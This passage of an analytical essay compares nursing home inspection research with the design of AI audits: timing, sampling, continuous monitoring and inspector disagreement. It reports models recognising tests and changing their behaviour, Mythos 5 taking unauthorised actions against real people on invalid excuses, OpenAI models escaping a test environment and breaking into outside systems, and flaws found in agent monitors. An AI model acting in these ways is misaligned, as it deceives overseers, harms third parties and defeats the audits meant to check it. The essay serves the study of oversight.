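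Klerks and colleagues also ran a small study in which inspectors visited Dutch nursing homes unannounced and later returned for an announced visit. The surprise visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, even though the homes had time to fix problems before the second visit. But the first visit may have shown inspectors where to look on the second. Klerks and colleagues concluded that surprise visits gave a better view of the care itself and were less of a burden, while announced visits were better for judging how a home was organised.

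The study with the strongest design is *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals to announced or unannounced visits. Every hospital in the study received a date for a meeting between inspectors and its managers, so all of them expected an inspection during the two days before it. Inspectors visited eleven hospitals when expected and the other twelve about three months early.

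Inspectors made 16,202 ratings against 113 indicators. Hospitals fell short on 4.0% of ratings in surprise visits and 3.5% in announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.54). Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise visits to double the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and their results make an effect that large unlikely. A smaller effect remains possible, because the margin of error includes an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, which would be substantial compared with a failure rate of 3.5%.

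Managers in the trial who knew the date also had little reason to prepare, because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish individual results or count them towards accreditation. A US nursing home, which can lose money and residents after a bad inspection, has much more reason to prepare.

Hinchcliff and colleagues describe an Australian trial in which 20 health care organisations and seven general practices got two days' notice of an inspection. Inspectors were more critical of clinical care than of administration, and a significant proportion of the organisations received a different accreditation result from their previous, announced inspection. Real changes in quality between the two inspections could explain some of the difference. The trial was also small and covered only some of the standards, and Hinchcliff and colleagues thought the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion.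 Australia has since made short-notice assessments mandatory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment*.

Evidence from outside health care is mixed too. The Dutch public health institute RIVM found no difference between announced and unannounced inspections of drug manufacturers, probably because these companies run very strict quality systems. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* reports that Finnish food producers received the top grade in 50.6% of announced inspections but only 37.8% of unannounced ones. The second-worst grade, C, was more than twice as common in unannounced inspections (16.2% against 6.5%), but dairies did slightly better when inspectors came unannounced. The inspectors did not choose at random which visits to announce, so they may have saved surprise visits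 for sites they already distrusted.

Most of these results fit the explanation that surprise helps when a business can fix a problem quickly and the result matters to it. In Finland, poor grades for protective clothing were 7.8 times as common in unannounced inspections as in announced ones, and workers can put on clean coats in five minutes. By contrast, a drug manufacturer cannot rebuild its quality system between learning of an inspection and the visit. This explanation is based on a handful of studies with different designs, and nobody has tested it directly.

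AI auditors may be able to announce some of their work in advance, such as interviews with engineers and reviews of training procedures, because these need preparation and a company cannot easily improvise good answers. They should not disclose when they will sample live decisions or count the people who review those decisions. *Publication of inspection frameworks* describes how the Dutch health care inspectorate already combines the two approaches. It announces the theme of a coming round of inspections but not which organisations it will visit or when.

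Inspections can also change outcomes that are not on the inspectors' list. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 American hospitals during unannounced Joint Commission inspections from 2008 to 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions.

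The effect is small, and its margin of error only just excludes zero. When Barnett and colleagues randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real decrease was larger than in 99.5% of the shuffles. At major teaching hospitals the adjusted decrease was 0.38 points. A common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest and two measures of patient safety did not change significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggest clinicians become more vigilant in general when inspectors are around. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure vigilance.

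The study did not include announced inspections, so it cannot show that surprise mattered. It suggests that people sometimes do better work when observed, rather than only appearing to. Hospital staff who read an AI system's alarms may also work better during an audit. That would benefit patients that week, but the audit results would be misleading about the care patients receive at other times.

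### When auditors test a different system from the one people use

A public chatbot is a model plus the company's instructions and filters, and often a web search. Programmers can usually reach the same model through a developer interface, or API, which may lack some of these additions. Someone who tests through the API may therefore be testing a different system from the one the public uses.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), adds that errors in 5.9% of answers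 could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. A reader cannot tell who is right without knowing which questions the nonprofit compared and which safeguards, if any, were missing. Anthropic also said it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve replies to people asking for voting advice, so even a test on the website could soon be out of date.

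In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five AI models on election questions through developer interfaces. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun article *AI doesn't have all the answers* that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

Anthropic complained that testers might have seen a worse version of its product, and nobody accused it of showing them a better one. But a company that controls an auditor's access could exploit the same gap in its own favour by giving the auditor's account stricter filters or a slower, more accurate model. Adding human reviewers during the audit would have the same effect without changing the software.

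Auditors sometimes have good reasons to test a version of a system that users do not get. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. It ran the test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and, in nine of 43 runs, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

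Testing without safeguards shows what might happen if they failed, which a regulator needs to know, but not how often an ordinary customer would have problems. An audit report should therefore list the model version, instructions, filters and human checks that were in place, and where possible give separate results with the safeguards on and off.

### When the model recognises the test

In a nursing home, the staff notice the inspectors. An AI model can itself detect an audit, even one that nobody at the company knows about, because test questions often differ from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

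UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure does not show how often this suspicion made the model behave better. It would also be more informative alongside the rate in everyday use, because if the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion would not make it behave differently for auditors.

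Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's test results, describes an investigation of the model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the investigation linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%.

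cheema objects that the system card offers almost no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, or whether they made it better or worse. The objection is a strong one. Imagine if Chen and Dillender had found that staff noticed inspectors at 43% of homes but had not counted the extra nurses. Readers would know that inspections were affecting the homes without knowing how far to discount the results.

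OpenAI says its newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Even full access to a model may not show why it behaves well. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

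A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is in a test, because it may believe that the people it harms are part of the exercise. A nursing home manager has no comparable reason to neglect residents in front of an inspector. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's original test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for believing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

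### Which remedies carry over

The simplest way to find out what users get is to use the service as they do. The Dutch health inspectorate tried this in care for older people by sending in "mystery guests". Adams, Paul and colleagues (2015), in *The use of mystery guests by the Dutch Health Inspectorate*, advise regulators to carry out an ethical analysis before using the method. The ethical problems are much smaller with a public chatbot. An auditor can open an ordinary account, ask about voter registration, for example, and compare the answer with the official rules, without deceiving anyone vulnerable or needing permission to enter a building.

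This remedy works well against a special set-up for auditors, as long as the company cannot identify the auditor's accounts. It works less well for systems without public access. An auditor who posed as an emergency patient to test a hospital's AI would take a doctor's time away from a sick person. Auditors also cannot deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in a live service, where it could cause real harm.

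For those systems, auditors can check records of ordinary use. Daily payroll records revealed the extra staff in nursing homes, and an AI auditor could similarly ask a deployer for daily records of reviewers' hours, software versions and how often people overruled the system. If overrides tripled during the audit and returned to normal the next morning, the auditor would have reason to ask the deployer why. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would cover the 100 days before an audit.

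Records also show how common a problem is. NPR's reporter got four of five chatbots to list candidates for a voter to consider, but only after two or three prompts. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 real conversations from one week. About 0.01% of the American conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. This suggests that such requests are rare, but it does not measure how well Claude answered them. Anthropic was also analysing its own data. An outside auditor would need to draw the sample and check the answers while protecting users' privacy.

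Records also help with evaluation awareness, because they show how the model acted while doing real work. But they contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that safety tests create on purpose, and they may come from a version that the company has since replaced.

Unannounced visits stop nursing home managers from preparing, but they do little against evaluation awareness. A model that can recognise a test from its contents can change its behaviour without preparation. Sending a second team, as CMS does with comparative inspections, also helps less than it would in a nursing home, because two independent teams may reach the same wrong conclusion if the model recognises both tests.

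More realistic tests should help, and so should tools for examining a model's internal activity, which have no equivalent in a nursing home. Until these are reliable, auditors should treat a clean result as weak evidence if the model probably knew it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model appeared to believe that nothing was real. Nursing home inspectors can reason similarly, since a home that fails with extra nurses on duty is unlikely to do better without them.

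## How predictable timing changes effort between visits

Most of the extra staff who appear during an inspection are gone the next day. The timing of inspections also affects nursing homes during the rest of the year, because a home inspected last month can be fairly sure it won't have another routine inspection this month. Gandhi and colleagues measured how homes respond and estimated how many lives regulators could save by making inspections harder to predict.

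### Effort between inspections

The inspection hazard is the probability that a home's next routine inspection happens this week, given that it hasn't happened already. It stays near zero for about 35 weeks after an inspection, then rises steeply until the next one. The 12-month average and the 15-month limit encourage this pattern, because a state agency that has to meet both can rarely return early.

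Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures of effort into one index. Seven come from payroll records for 2017 to 2019: total hours of care per resident, hours worked by registered nurses, by administrators and by full-time staff, overtime, weekend hours, and whether the home used contract workers. The other two are the share of residents whom staff did not physically restrain and the share not given antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to sedate residents.

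The weights come from factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates one hidden quantity behind several measures that rise and fall together. Total hours (0.99) and weekend hours (0.89) are most closely related to that quantity, while restraint use and contract work have almost no relation to it. The index therefore mostly measures staffing and cannot show directly whether nurses were more attentive.

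Gandhi and colleagues compared each home's effort over the inspection cycle with its effort in week 30, adjusting for the calendar week. They reported changes in units of the standard deviation of the home's effort during weeks 21 to 30, when an inspection is unlikely, so one unit is the size of an ordinary fluctuation in those weeks.

Apart from a spike during the inspection, effort follows a U shape. It stays above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks afterward, while inspectors may still return to check corrections, and then levels off. It rises again as the next inspection becomes more likely. These changes are small. Outside the inspection week, homes add no more than about 0.04 hours of care per resident per day to their mid-cycle level, which is less than three extra hours of work a day for an average home of 71 residents.

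Homes seem to respond to the general risk of an inspection, since few appear to know the date. Gandhi and colleagues used a freedom of information request to get inspection start dates, which Chen and Dillender did not have. Staffing jumped when inspectors arrived but not in the days before, which weakens the earlier hints of last-minute preparation. Inspections that came ten weeks sooner found slightly more deficiencies (about 0.1 more). Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles increased their effort sooner.

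### Deaths over the inspection cycle

Residents' survival follows the same U shape. Gandhi and colleagues examined 16.9 million stays between 2013 and 2019 and found that residents' chances of surviving the next four weeks were lowest in the middle of the cycle, when effort was also lowest.

An increase in effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4% lower mortality. About 4.1% of residents die in any four-week period, so this is a decrease of roughly 0.22 percentage points. But outside the inspection week, effort varies by less than 0.2 standard deviations over the cycle, which implies a change in mortality of about 1% at most. This effect would be too small to notice in a single home, but it adds up across more than a million residents.

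Nearly all of the effect on survival was among people in the first 12 weeks of their stay, many of whom had just left hospital. Survival barely changed for long-term residents. The effect was stronger in for-profit homes, which also varied their effort more. The link between effort and survival was at least as strong when Gandhi and colleagues measured survival 8, 12 or 26 weeks later, so the extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few days.

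A home could produce the same pattern without improving its care, by admitting healthier people or discharging sicker ones when an inspection seems close. Gandhi and colleagues found that admissions and discharges changed only modestly over the cycle. They also predicted each resident's survival from information recorded before or at admission, such as age, chronic conditions and the reason for a recent hospital stay. If homes were choosing healthier residents, average predicted survival should have risen before inspections, but it hardly moved. The researchers could rule out changes in predicted survival larger than 0.02% among all residents and 0.14% among people arriving or leaving.

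That check is limited because the prediction explains only about 9% of the variation in who survives 90 days. A low figure is normal because individual deaths are hard to predict, but it means homes could still be selecting residents based on factors the data do not record.

Gandhi and colleagues got around this problem with a further check that ignores which home a person entered. They used the distance from a person's home postcode to each nursing home to estimate where that person was likely to go, then calculated where those homes were in their inspection cycles. People whose nearby homes were at a high-effort stage survived at higher rates during the first 33 weeks after admission. A single home turning away sick applicants cannot produce this result, because those applicants still count under the same postcode. All the homes in an area would have to turn sicker people away at the same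 time, and the researchers found no sign of that. Selection is therefore an unlikely explanation, although only an experiment with inspection dates could rule it out.

### A model of the home's decision

No regulator has tried truly unpredictable nursing home inspections, so Gandhi and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate their effects. Each week, a home's manager chooses how much effort to pay for, without knowing whether inspectors will come. In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is:

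V(w, s) = max E[ −c(e, s) + h(w) × (R(s′) + βV₀) + (1 − h(w)) × βV(w + 1, s′) ]

V(w, s) is what the home expects to gain from week w onwards with a built-up stock of effort s. This week's effort is e, its cost is c, and the inspection hazard is h(w). If inspectors come, the home gets a reward R, which is larger when it expects fewer deficiencies, and starts a new cycle worth V₀. Otherwise, it moves on to week w + 1 with its updated stock, s′. The factor β is set at 0.99, so next week counts slightly less than this week. "Max E" means that the manager chooses the effort target with the best average outcome, because illness and resignations can push actual effort above or below that target.

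When h(w) is close to zero, effort costs money now and brings almost no chance of a reward this week, so the manager has a reason to wait. But waiting until the last moment is expensive too, because effort costs more per unit as it increases and sudden changes cost extra. A home that doubles its staff in a week has to pay for overtime, recruitment and training. Because of these costs, homes build up their effort gradually.

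Past effort also fades quickly. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that each week's stock consists of 75% of the current week's effort and 25% of the previous stock, so the last two weeks make up about 94% of it. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that good staffing in spring has very little effect on an inspection in autumn.

Inspections also give the regulator information that goes out of date. The model divides a home's quality into a permanent part, which the regulator learns over the years, and a part that changes from week to week. Right after an inspection, the regulator's uncertainty is 6.4% of what it would be with no information. It then rises towards 53.3%, the share of quality that changes over time. The estimates imply that about half of what an inspection revealed about the changing part is out of date within six weeks, and about three quarters within three months.

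### Simulated schedules

Gandhi and colleagues used the model to compare schedules. All numbers in this table are model estimates. Lives saved are relative to no inspections, and information is the average share of the variation in quality that the regulator can account for.

| Schedule | Lives saved a year | Change from now | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | – | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable, same number of inspections | 978 | +92 | 54.8% |
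| Fully predictable, same number of inspections | 771 | −115 | 56.3% |
| 25% more inspections, current timing | 1,112 | +226 | 58.9% |
| 25% more inspections, unpredictable | 1,225 | +339 | 56.8% |
| 25% fewer inspections, current timing | 661 | −225 | 53.7% |
| 25% fewer inspections, unpredictable | 735 | −151 | 52.8% |

Making inspection timing unpredictable would save about as many additional lives as doing 10% more inspections, without the added cost, which matters because many states already have backlogs. Shi told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that "Predictability turns inspections into a countdown." The school's summary puts the gain at about 12%, a figure from an earlier version of the study that Gandhi and colleagues published in November 2025.

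Unpredictable timing would give the regulator only slightly less information, partly because each home's long-run quality, which the regulator already knows, accounts for 46.7% of the variation. Inspections on the current schedule add less than ten percentage points to that. Some homes would go much longer without an inspection, but the regulator's knowledge of them would already be out of date under the current system.

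Gandhi and colleagues also describe additional inspections as 50% more effective when timing is unpredictable. That figure appears to compare adding inspections and making their timing unpredictable (339 lives saved) with adding inspections alone (226). For a regulator whose timing was already unpredictable, 25% more inspections would save another 247 lives, only about 9% more than the 226 saved by adding inspections alone.

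The study estimates that current inspections save 886 lives, with a statistical range of 841 to 930. The range reflects uncertainty about the model's estimated parameters, but not the possibility that the model is wrong, for example because effort affects survival less than the data suggest. The simulations also leave out the benefits of correcting deficiencies and publishing results, so inspections as a whole may save more lives than the table shows. The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact number, because homes' actual behaviour shows that effort rises with the hazard.

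### Why a steady risk produces more effort

The benefit of unpredictable timing depends on how effort responds to the risk of inspection. Gandhi and colleagues found a concave relationship, in which going from no risk to a small risk increases effort more than going from a small risk to a slightly larger one.

Suppose a home's effort each week equals the square root of its percent chance of being inspected that week. If the chance alternates between 0% and 4%, effort alternates between 0 and 2, for an average of 1. If the chance is always 2%, effort is always about 1.41. The average chance is the same, but the steady schedule produces 41% more effort. The difference is smaller in real homes because they plan ahead and change staffing slowly.

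The two schedules would be equally good if effort rose in proportion to the risk of inspection. If homes ignored small risks and responded only to large ones, concentrating inspections would work better. A regulator that wanted to copy the nursing home result elsewhere would therefore need some evidence that the firms it oversees respond to small risks of inspection.

If each home had a steady 1 in 52 chance of an inspection every week, the average gap between inspections would be a year, but about 28% of gaps ((51/52)⁶⁵) would exceed the limit of 15 months, or 65 weeks.

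A state could keep the same weekly chance and inspect every home still waiting in week 65. The average gap would then fall to about 37 weeks, and the state would need about 40% more inspections. It could instead lower the weekly chance to 0.7% to bring the average back to a year, but then about 63% of homes would reach week 65 without an inspection and know that one was certain. To get the full benefit in the table, states would need Congress to relax the 65-week limit, or they would have to find more inspectors. The limit has a good purpose, though, because without it residents of a dangerous home could by chance wait two years for an inspection.

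### When predictable timing is better

Economists have studied this choice in theory. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality switches between high and low and is more likely to be high if the firm makes an effort. The firm cares about its reputation, and inspections reveal its current quality to the public. The regulator wants the firm to make an effort at all times, but each inspection costs money.

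The firm keeps working only if the next inspection always seems close enough. In the model, the average of e^(−(r+λ)T) must never fall below a threshold q. T is the time until the next inspection, r is how impatient the firm is, λ is how quickly quality changes, and q is higher when effort is more expensive. If r + λ is 1 per year and q is one half, a fixed schedule needs an inspection every 36 weeks, while a random schedule in which an inspection is equally likely at any moment needs only one a year on average. The fixed schedule uses 44% more inspections because it has to be frequent enough to motivate a firm that has just been inspected, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary as the next date approaches.

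A regulator that mainly wants to learn should instead space its inspections evenly, because it learns almost nothing from inspecting again a week later. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when firms already care about quality and the regulator values information highly. They suggest aircraft safety checks as an example.

If both purposes matter, the best policy can combine a quiet period with random visits. The regulator leaves recently inspected firms alone for a set time. When that time is up, it inspects some of them at once and moves the rest to a second list, from which it picks at random. A firm's chance of being picked doesn't depend on how long it has been on the second list, so the firm can't use that time to predict when inspectors will come.

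In theory, the best inspection schedule also depends on the kind of work. When effort mainly produces breakthroughs, as at a start-up, regular reviews are the cheapest way to motivate people. When effort mainly prevents breakdowns, random inspections can be cheaper, because someone who neglects maintenance may cause a disaster before a distant review and so has little reason to fear the review. Nursing care is mostly maintenance in this sense, and so is checking an AI system's decisions. However, if a single inspection often misses neglect, a second one soon afterwards may miss it too, which is a reason to leave some time between visits.

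Honest self-reporting can also favour a fixed schedule. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm that can volunteer that it is breaking the rules. In that model, the best arrangement uses regular inspections and suspends them while the firm is reporting a problem. A fixed timetable might therefore be reasonable for a developer that promptly disclosed its own failures, but the auditor would first need a way to know that the disclosures were complete.

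### What this means for yearly AI audits

Under the yearly audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the auditor, so it will know when the audit is coming. This timing is close to the fully predictable schedule, which saved the fewest lives of the schedules simulated with the same number of inspections.

The comparison with AI audits is strongest where safeguards are expensive and easy to scale back. A bank that pays people to review an AI system's loan decisions could cut their hours for eight months after an audit. The estimate of 92 lives applies only to nursing care.

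An audit result also becomes outdated, possibly faster than an inspection result. If a system had a 5% chance of an important change each week, the probability that it was still the audited version would be about 51% after three months and 7% after a year. The 5% is only an illustration, and the chance could be much lower at a hospital that deliberately keeps its system fixed.

A nursing home's care may get worse without anyone recording it, but the deployer of an AI system can log every change to the model or its instructions. The auditor can then find out exactly when a result stopped applying.

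### Sampling live records at random

The simplest improvement to a yearly audit is to examine the whole year. Nursing home inspectors learn a lot by watching care as it happens, so effort just before a visit strongly affects what they find. An AI auditor could draw logged decisions at random from all 52 weeks and check how staff handled them. If the company added reviewers in the two weeks before the audit, they would affect only about 4% of the sample. Knowing the audit date would then help the company little, as long as it could not alter or delete the logs.

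Random sampling can also uncover things that a company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes using it, along with whistleblower protection, to find important AI systems that auditors have not assessed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI does for them. It recommends letting auditors choose many cases by importance or warning signs, but choosing some at random to track trends.

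The paper also calculates how many random checks an auditor needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming that failures are independent. The auditor needs 59 checks if 5% of cases are faulty, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Making 2,995 checks would be infeasible for nursing home inspectors, but it may be manageable for a program that checks a chatbot's answers against official voting rules. It would still be expensive if a doctor had to read every case.

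Cheap checks also make it easier to keep audits unpredictable while avoiding long gaps between them. Suppose an auditor replaces one large yearly audit with small checks that each week have a 12 in 52 chance of happening. The deployer never knows when the next one will come, but the chance of going half a year without one is only about 1 in 900.

Choosing audit dates at random helps only if the company being audited doesn't know them in advance. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds. In one strategy, the company reports honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check and adds five percentage points to the figure in all the others. The auditor sees no error, even if it chose the rounds at random, because the company knows the choice in advance.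 If the auditor keeps the choice private, the company can no longer limit its honest reporting to the rounds that will be checked.

A company could also conceal an exaggeration by reporting on a small sample. The simulated auditor allows for chance when it compares a reported figure with the true one. If the company reports 40%, the allowance is about three percentage points for a sample of 1,000 cases but nearly ten for a sample of 100, so a five-point exaggeration would exceed the allowance only in the larger sample. Burnat and Davidson therefore tested a rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. They invented the companies' strategies to test audit rules, so the results show how cheating could work but not how often it happens.

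### Auditing again after a change

A government could also require a new audit whenever a company makes a significant change to its system, as Vietnam does for high-risk systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for auditing throughout a system's life and using the results to guide updates. On this view, an audit succeeds if the updated model meets the standard.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists other events that can trigger an audit: safety incidents, unexpected gains in capability, unusual entries in monitoring logs and releases without the required approval. It also warns that every audit takes up engineers' time with interviews, document requests and follow-up work, and that some of this time would otherwise have gone into safety. It therefore recommends frequent audits only where systems change quickly or the stakes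 are high.

The hardest part is deciding which changes should trigger a full audit. A new model clearly should, but a single sentence added to a chatbot's instructions could be harmless or could remove an important safeguard. If the company decides, it can call a large change minor or divide it into several small ones. It would be reasonable to run a fixed set of tests after every change, and a full audit if the results moved by more than an agreed amount.

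Audits triggered by changes to a system also don't monitor the people who work with it. A hospital that keeps the same software for two years could, without triggering an audit, halve the number of staff who read its alarms. Like a nursing home after its last revisit, it would go a long time without being checked. This kind of audit therefore works best alongside random checks of daily records.

A 2026 case shows how difficult it can be to start an investigation after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the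 relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues argue that agreeing on access in advance would make such investigations faster.

### Checking continuously

Continuous checks remove the quiet period between audits. A program could send a chatbot the same 500 questions every night, or raise an alert when staff stop overruling an AI system's decisions. The EU's AI Act already requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. But the companies do this monitoring themselves, so an outsider still has to check that their reports are true.

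Even if the company doesn't know when automated checks will run, it can learn what they measure. It could tune its chatbot to answer those 500 questions perfectly while other answers got worse, and a model that recognised the questions could behave differently when it saw them. The auditor should therefore keep changing the questions and compare the results with a random sample of real use.

Burnat and Davidson's simulation shows a weakness in audits that increase scrutiny only after finding a problem. Their auditor starts with two checks in 12 rounds and checks every round if it finds a gap of more than four percentage points. A company that knows when the two initial checks will happen can be honest both times and never trigger the extra checks.

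People can also provide continuous oversight. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers permanently host outside evaluators who have access similar to employees' and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Where this is not yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra investigations after serious incidents, but they do not consider this equivalent.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. This shows that an outsider with good access can find real problems quickly, but not whether a permanent presence would keep standards higher between reviews, the effect that Gandhi and colleagues measured in nursing homes. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting outside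 evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis.

A permanent team would be too expensive for most deployers. A hospital with one AI system could more easily afford nightly automated tests and a few unannounced samples of its records each month. An auditor could also use daily counts of the hours worked by the hospital's reviewers to look for the same U shape found in nursing home payroll data.

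## Why inspectors disagree and what they miss

Sampling records at random prevents a company from choosing what an auditor sees, but the auditor still has to spot the faults and decide how serious they are. U.S. nursing home inspectors all apply the same federal standards and grading grid, yet their results differ widely from state to state. Both the homes and the inspectors contribute to the difference.

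### How much results vary between states

In 2001, inspectors recorded an average of 2.9 deficiencies per home in Vermont and 11.2 in California, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Home Deficiency Trends and Survey and Certification Process Consistency* (2003). Inspectors recorded no deficiencies at a third of the homes they inspected in Virginia, but at least one at every home they inspected in Nevada.

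Serious deficiencies, meaning those graded G or higher for actual harm or immediate jeopardy, varied even more. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nursing Homes* (2005), inspectors recorded at least one in about 6% of California homes and 54% of Connecticut homes between July 2003 and January 2005. Yet California had the most deficiencies per home in 2001. Although the years differ, this suggests that a state's inspectors can record many problems and still grade few as serious.

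The gap remained in fiscal year 2023, when state averages ranged from 2.7 deficiencies per routine inspection in one midwestern state to 22.6 in one mid-Atlantic state, according to LeadingAge's *Nursing Home Survey & Certification Process Reform*. LeadingAge represents non-profit homes and campaigns for changes to inspections, so it has a reason to highlight extremes, and it does not name the two states. Some averages may also come from few inspections, because in 20 states more than three quarters of homes were overdue for inspection that year.

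Homes differ between states, for example in how many nurses they employ and how ill their residents are, but care rarely changes as fast as some inspection results have. The share of California homes with a serious deficiency fell by nearly 23 percentage points between 1999 and early 2005. State and CMS officials told GAO that inspectors' confusion over what counts as "actual harm" contributed to the fall.

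Elections help separate the two explanations because they can change who oversees the inspectors without changing the homes. *Oversight From Below and Above* (Boehmke, Shipan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 216,331 routine inspections, nearly all between 1999 and 2017. The analysis controlled for each home's size, staffing and ownership, lasting differences between states, and national trends. The model predicts 5.46 deficiencies per inspection where the state's lower chamber and the home's local legislators are conservative, and 6.89 where they are liberal, an increase of about 25%. Most of that increase is associated with the chamber as a whole rather than with the local legislators.

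This is only an association, and inspectors also recorded more deficiencies under Republican governors, which doesn't fit the pattern. Liberal legislatures could also have changed the homes themselves, for instance by paying them more, but better-funded homes should have fewer deficiencies. So politics probably influences inspectors, but it explains only a small part of the variation. The difference was 1.4 deficiencies, while state averages over the period ranged from 3.3 in Rhode Island to 11.1 in Delaware.

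### Sending a second team to the same home

A more direct test is to inspect the same home twice. Federal law requires CMS to check the state's work in at least 5% of inspected homes each year. About a fifth of these checks have been comparative inspections, in which a federal team inspects the home again after the state team. CMS tries to make the two visits alike. At the time of GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008), CMS told federal teams to arrive 10 to 30 working days after the state team, bring a similar number of inspectors and include at least half of the residents in the state's sample.

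A home can get worse in a month, so a deficiency that only the federal team records does not prove that the state team missed anything. Federal inspectors must therefore decide whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence available at the time. This judgment makes a big difference to the results. Between March 2002 and December 2004, 28% of comparative inspections found a serious deficiency that the state had not recorded. When GAO counted only the serious deficiencies that federal inspectors thought the state should have caught, the figure for fiscal years 2002 to 2007 was about 15%.

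That 15% is 142 of 976 comparative inspections. Less serious misses were far more common. In about 70% of comparisons, the state team missed at least one deficiency graded D to F, and the average was 2.5 per inspection. State teams typically record about seven deficiencies, so a team that missed another 2.5 would overlook more than a quarter of the total. The true share could be higher, because federal inspectors miss things too.

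One home had not had its required monthly drug reviews since June 2006. Federal inspectors cited this as a widespread failure, rated F, but the state team had not cited it. In 116 of the 142 inspections with a serious miss by the state team, at least one such miss concerned quality of care, which includes pressure sores, poor nutrition and preventable accidents.

GAO warned that these percentages do not apply to all state inspections, because CMS did not choose homes at random. Its regional offices considered the state team's performance and the home's characteristics, and some looked for homes where many residents had pressure sores. If the chosen homes were more troubled than average, a random sample would have produced fewer misses.

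Differences between states are even less reliable. Federal inspectors found that state teams had missed serious deficiencies in at least a quarter of comparisons in nine states, and found no such misses in seven others. But Wyoming's rate of 33% came from four misses in 12 comparisons. If every state team had the same 15% chance of a serious miss, a state with 12 comparisons would have four or more misses about 9% of the time and none about 14% of the time. Among 50 states, several would look very good or very bad by luck.

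These figures leave out most cases in which the state found the problem but graded it too low, because CMS did not yet require federal inspectors to assess the state's grades. An earlier GAO review examined 76 inspections, all at homes with a history of harming residents. In 39% of them, inspectors described actual harm in their report but graded it as something less.

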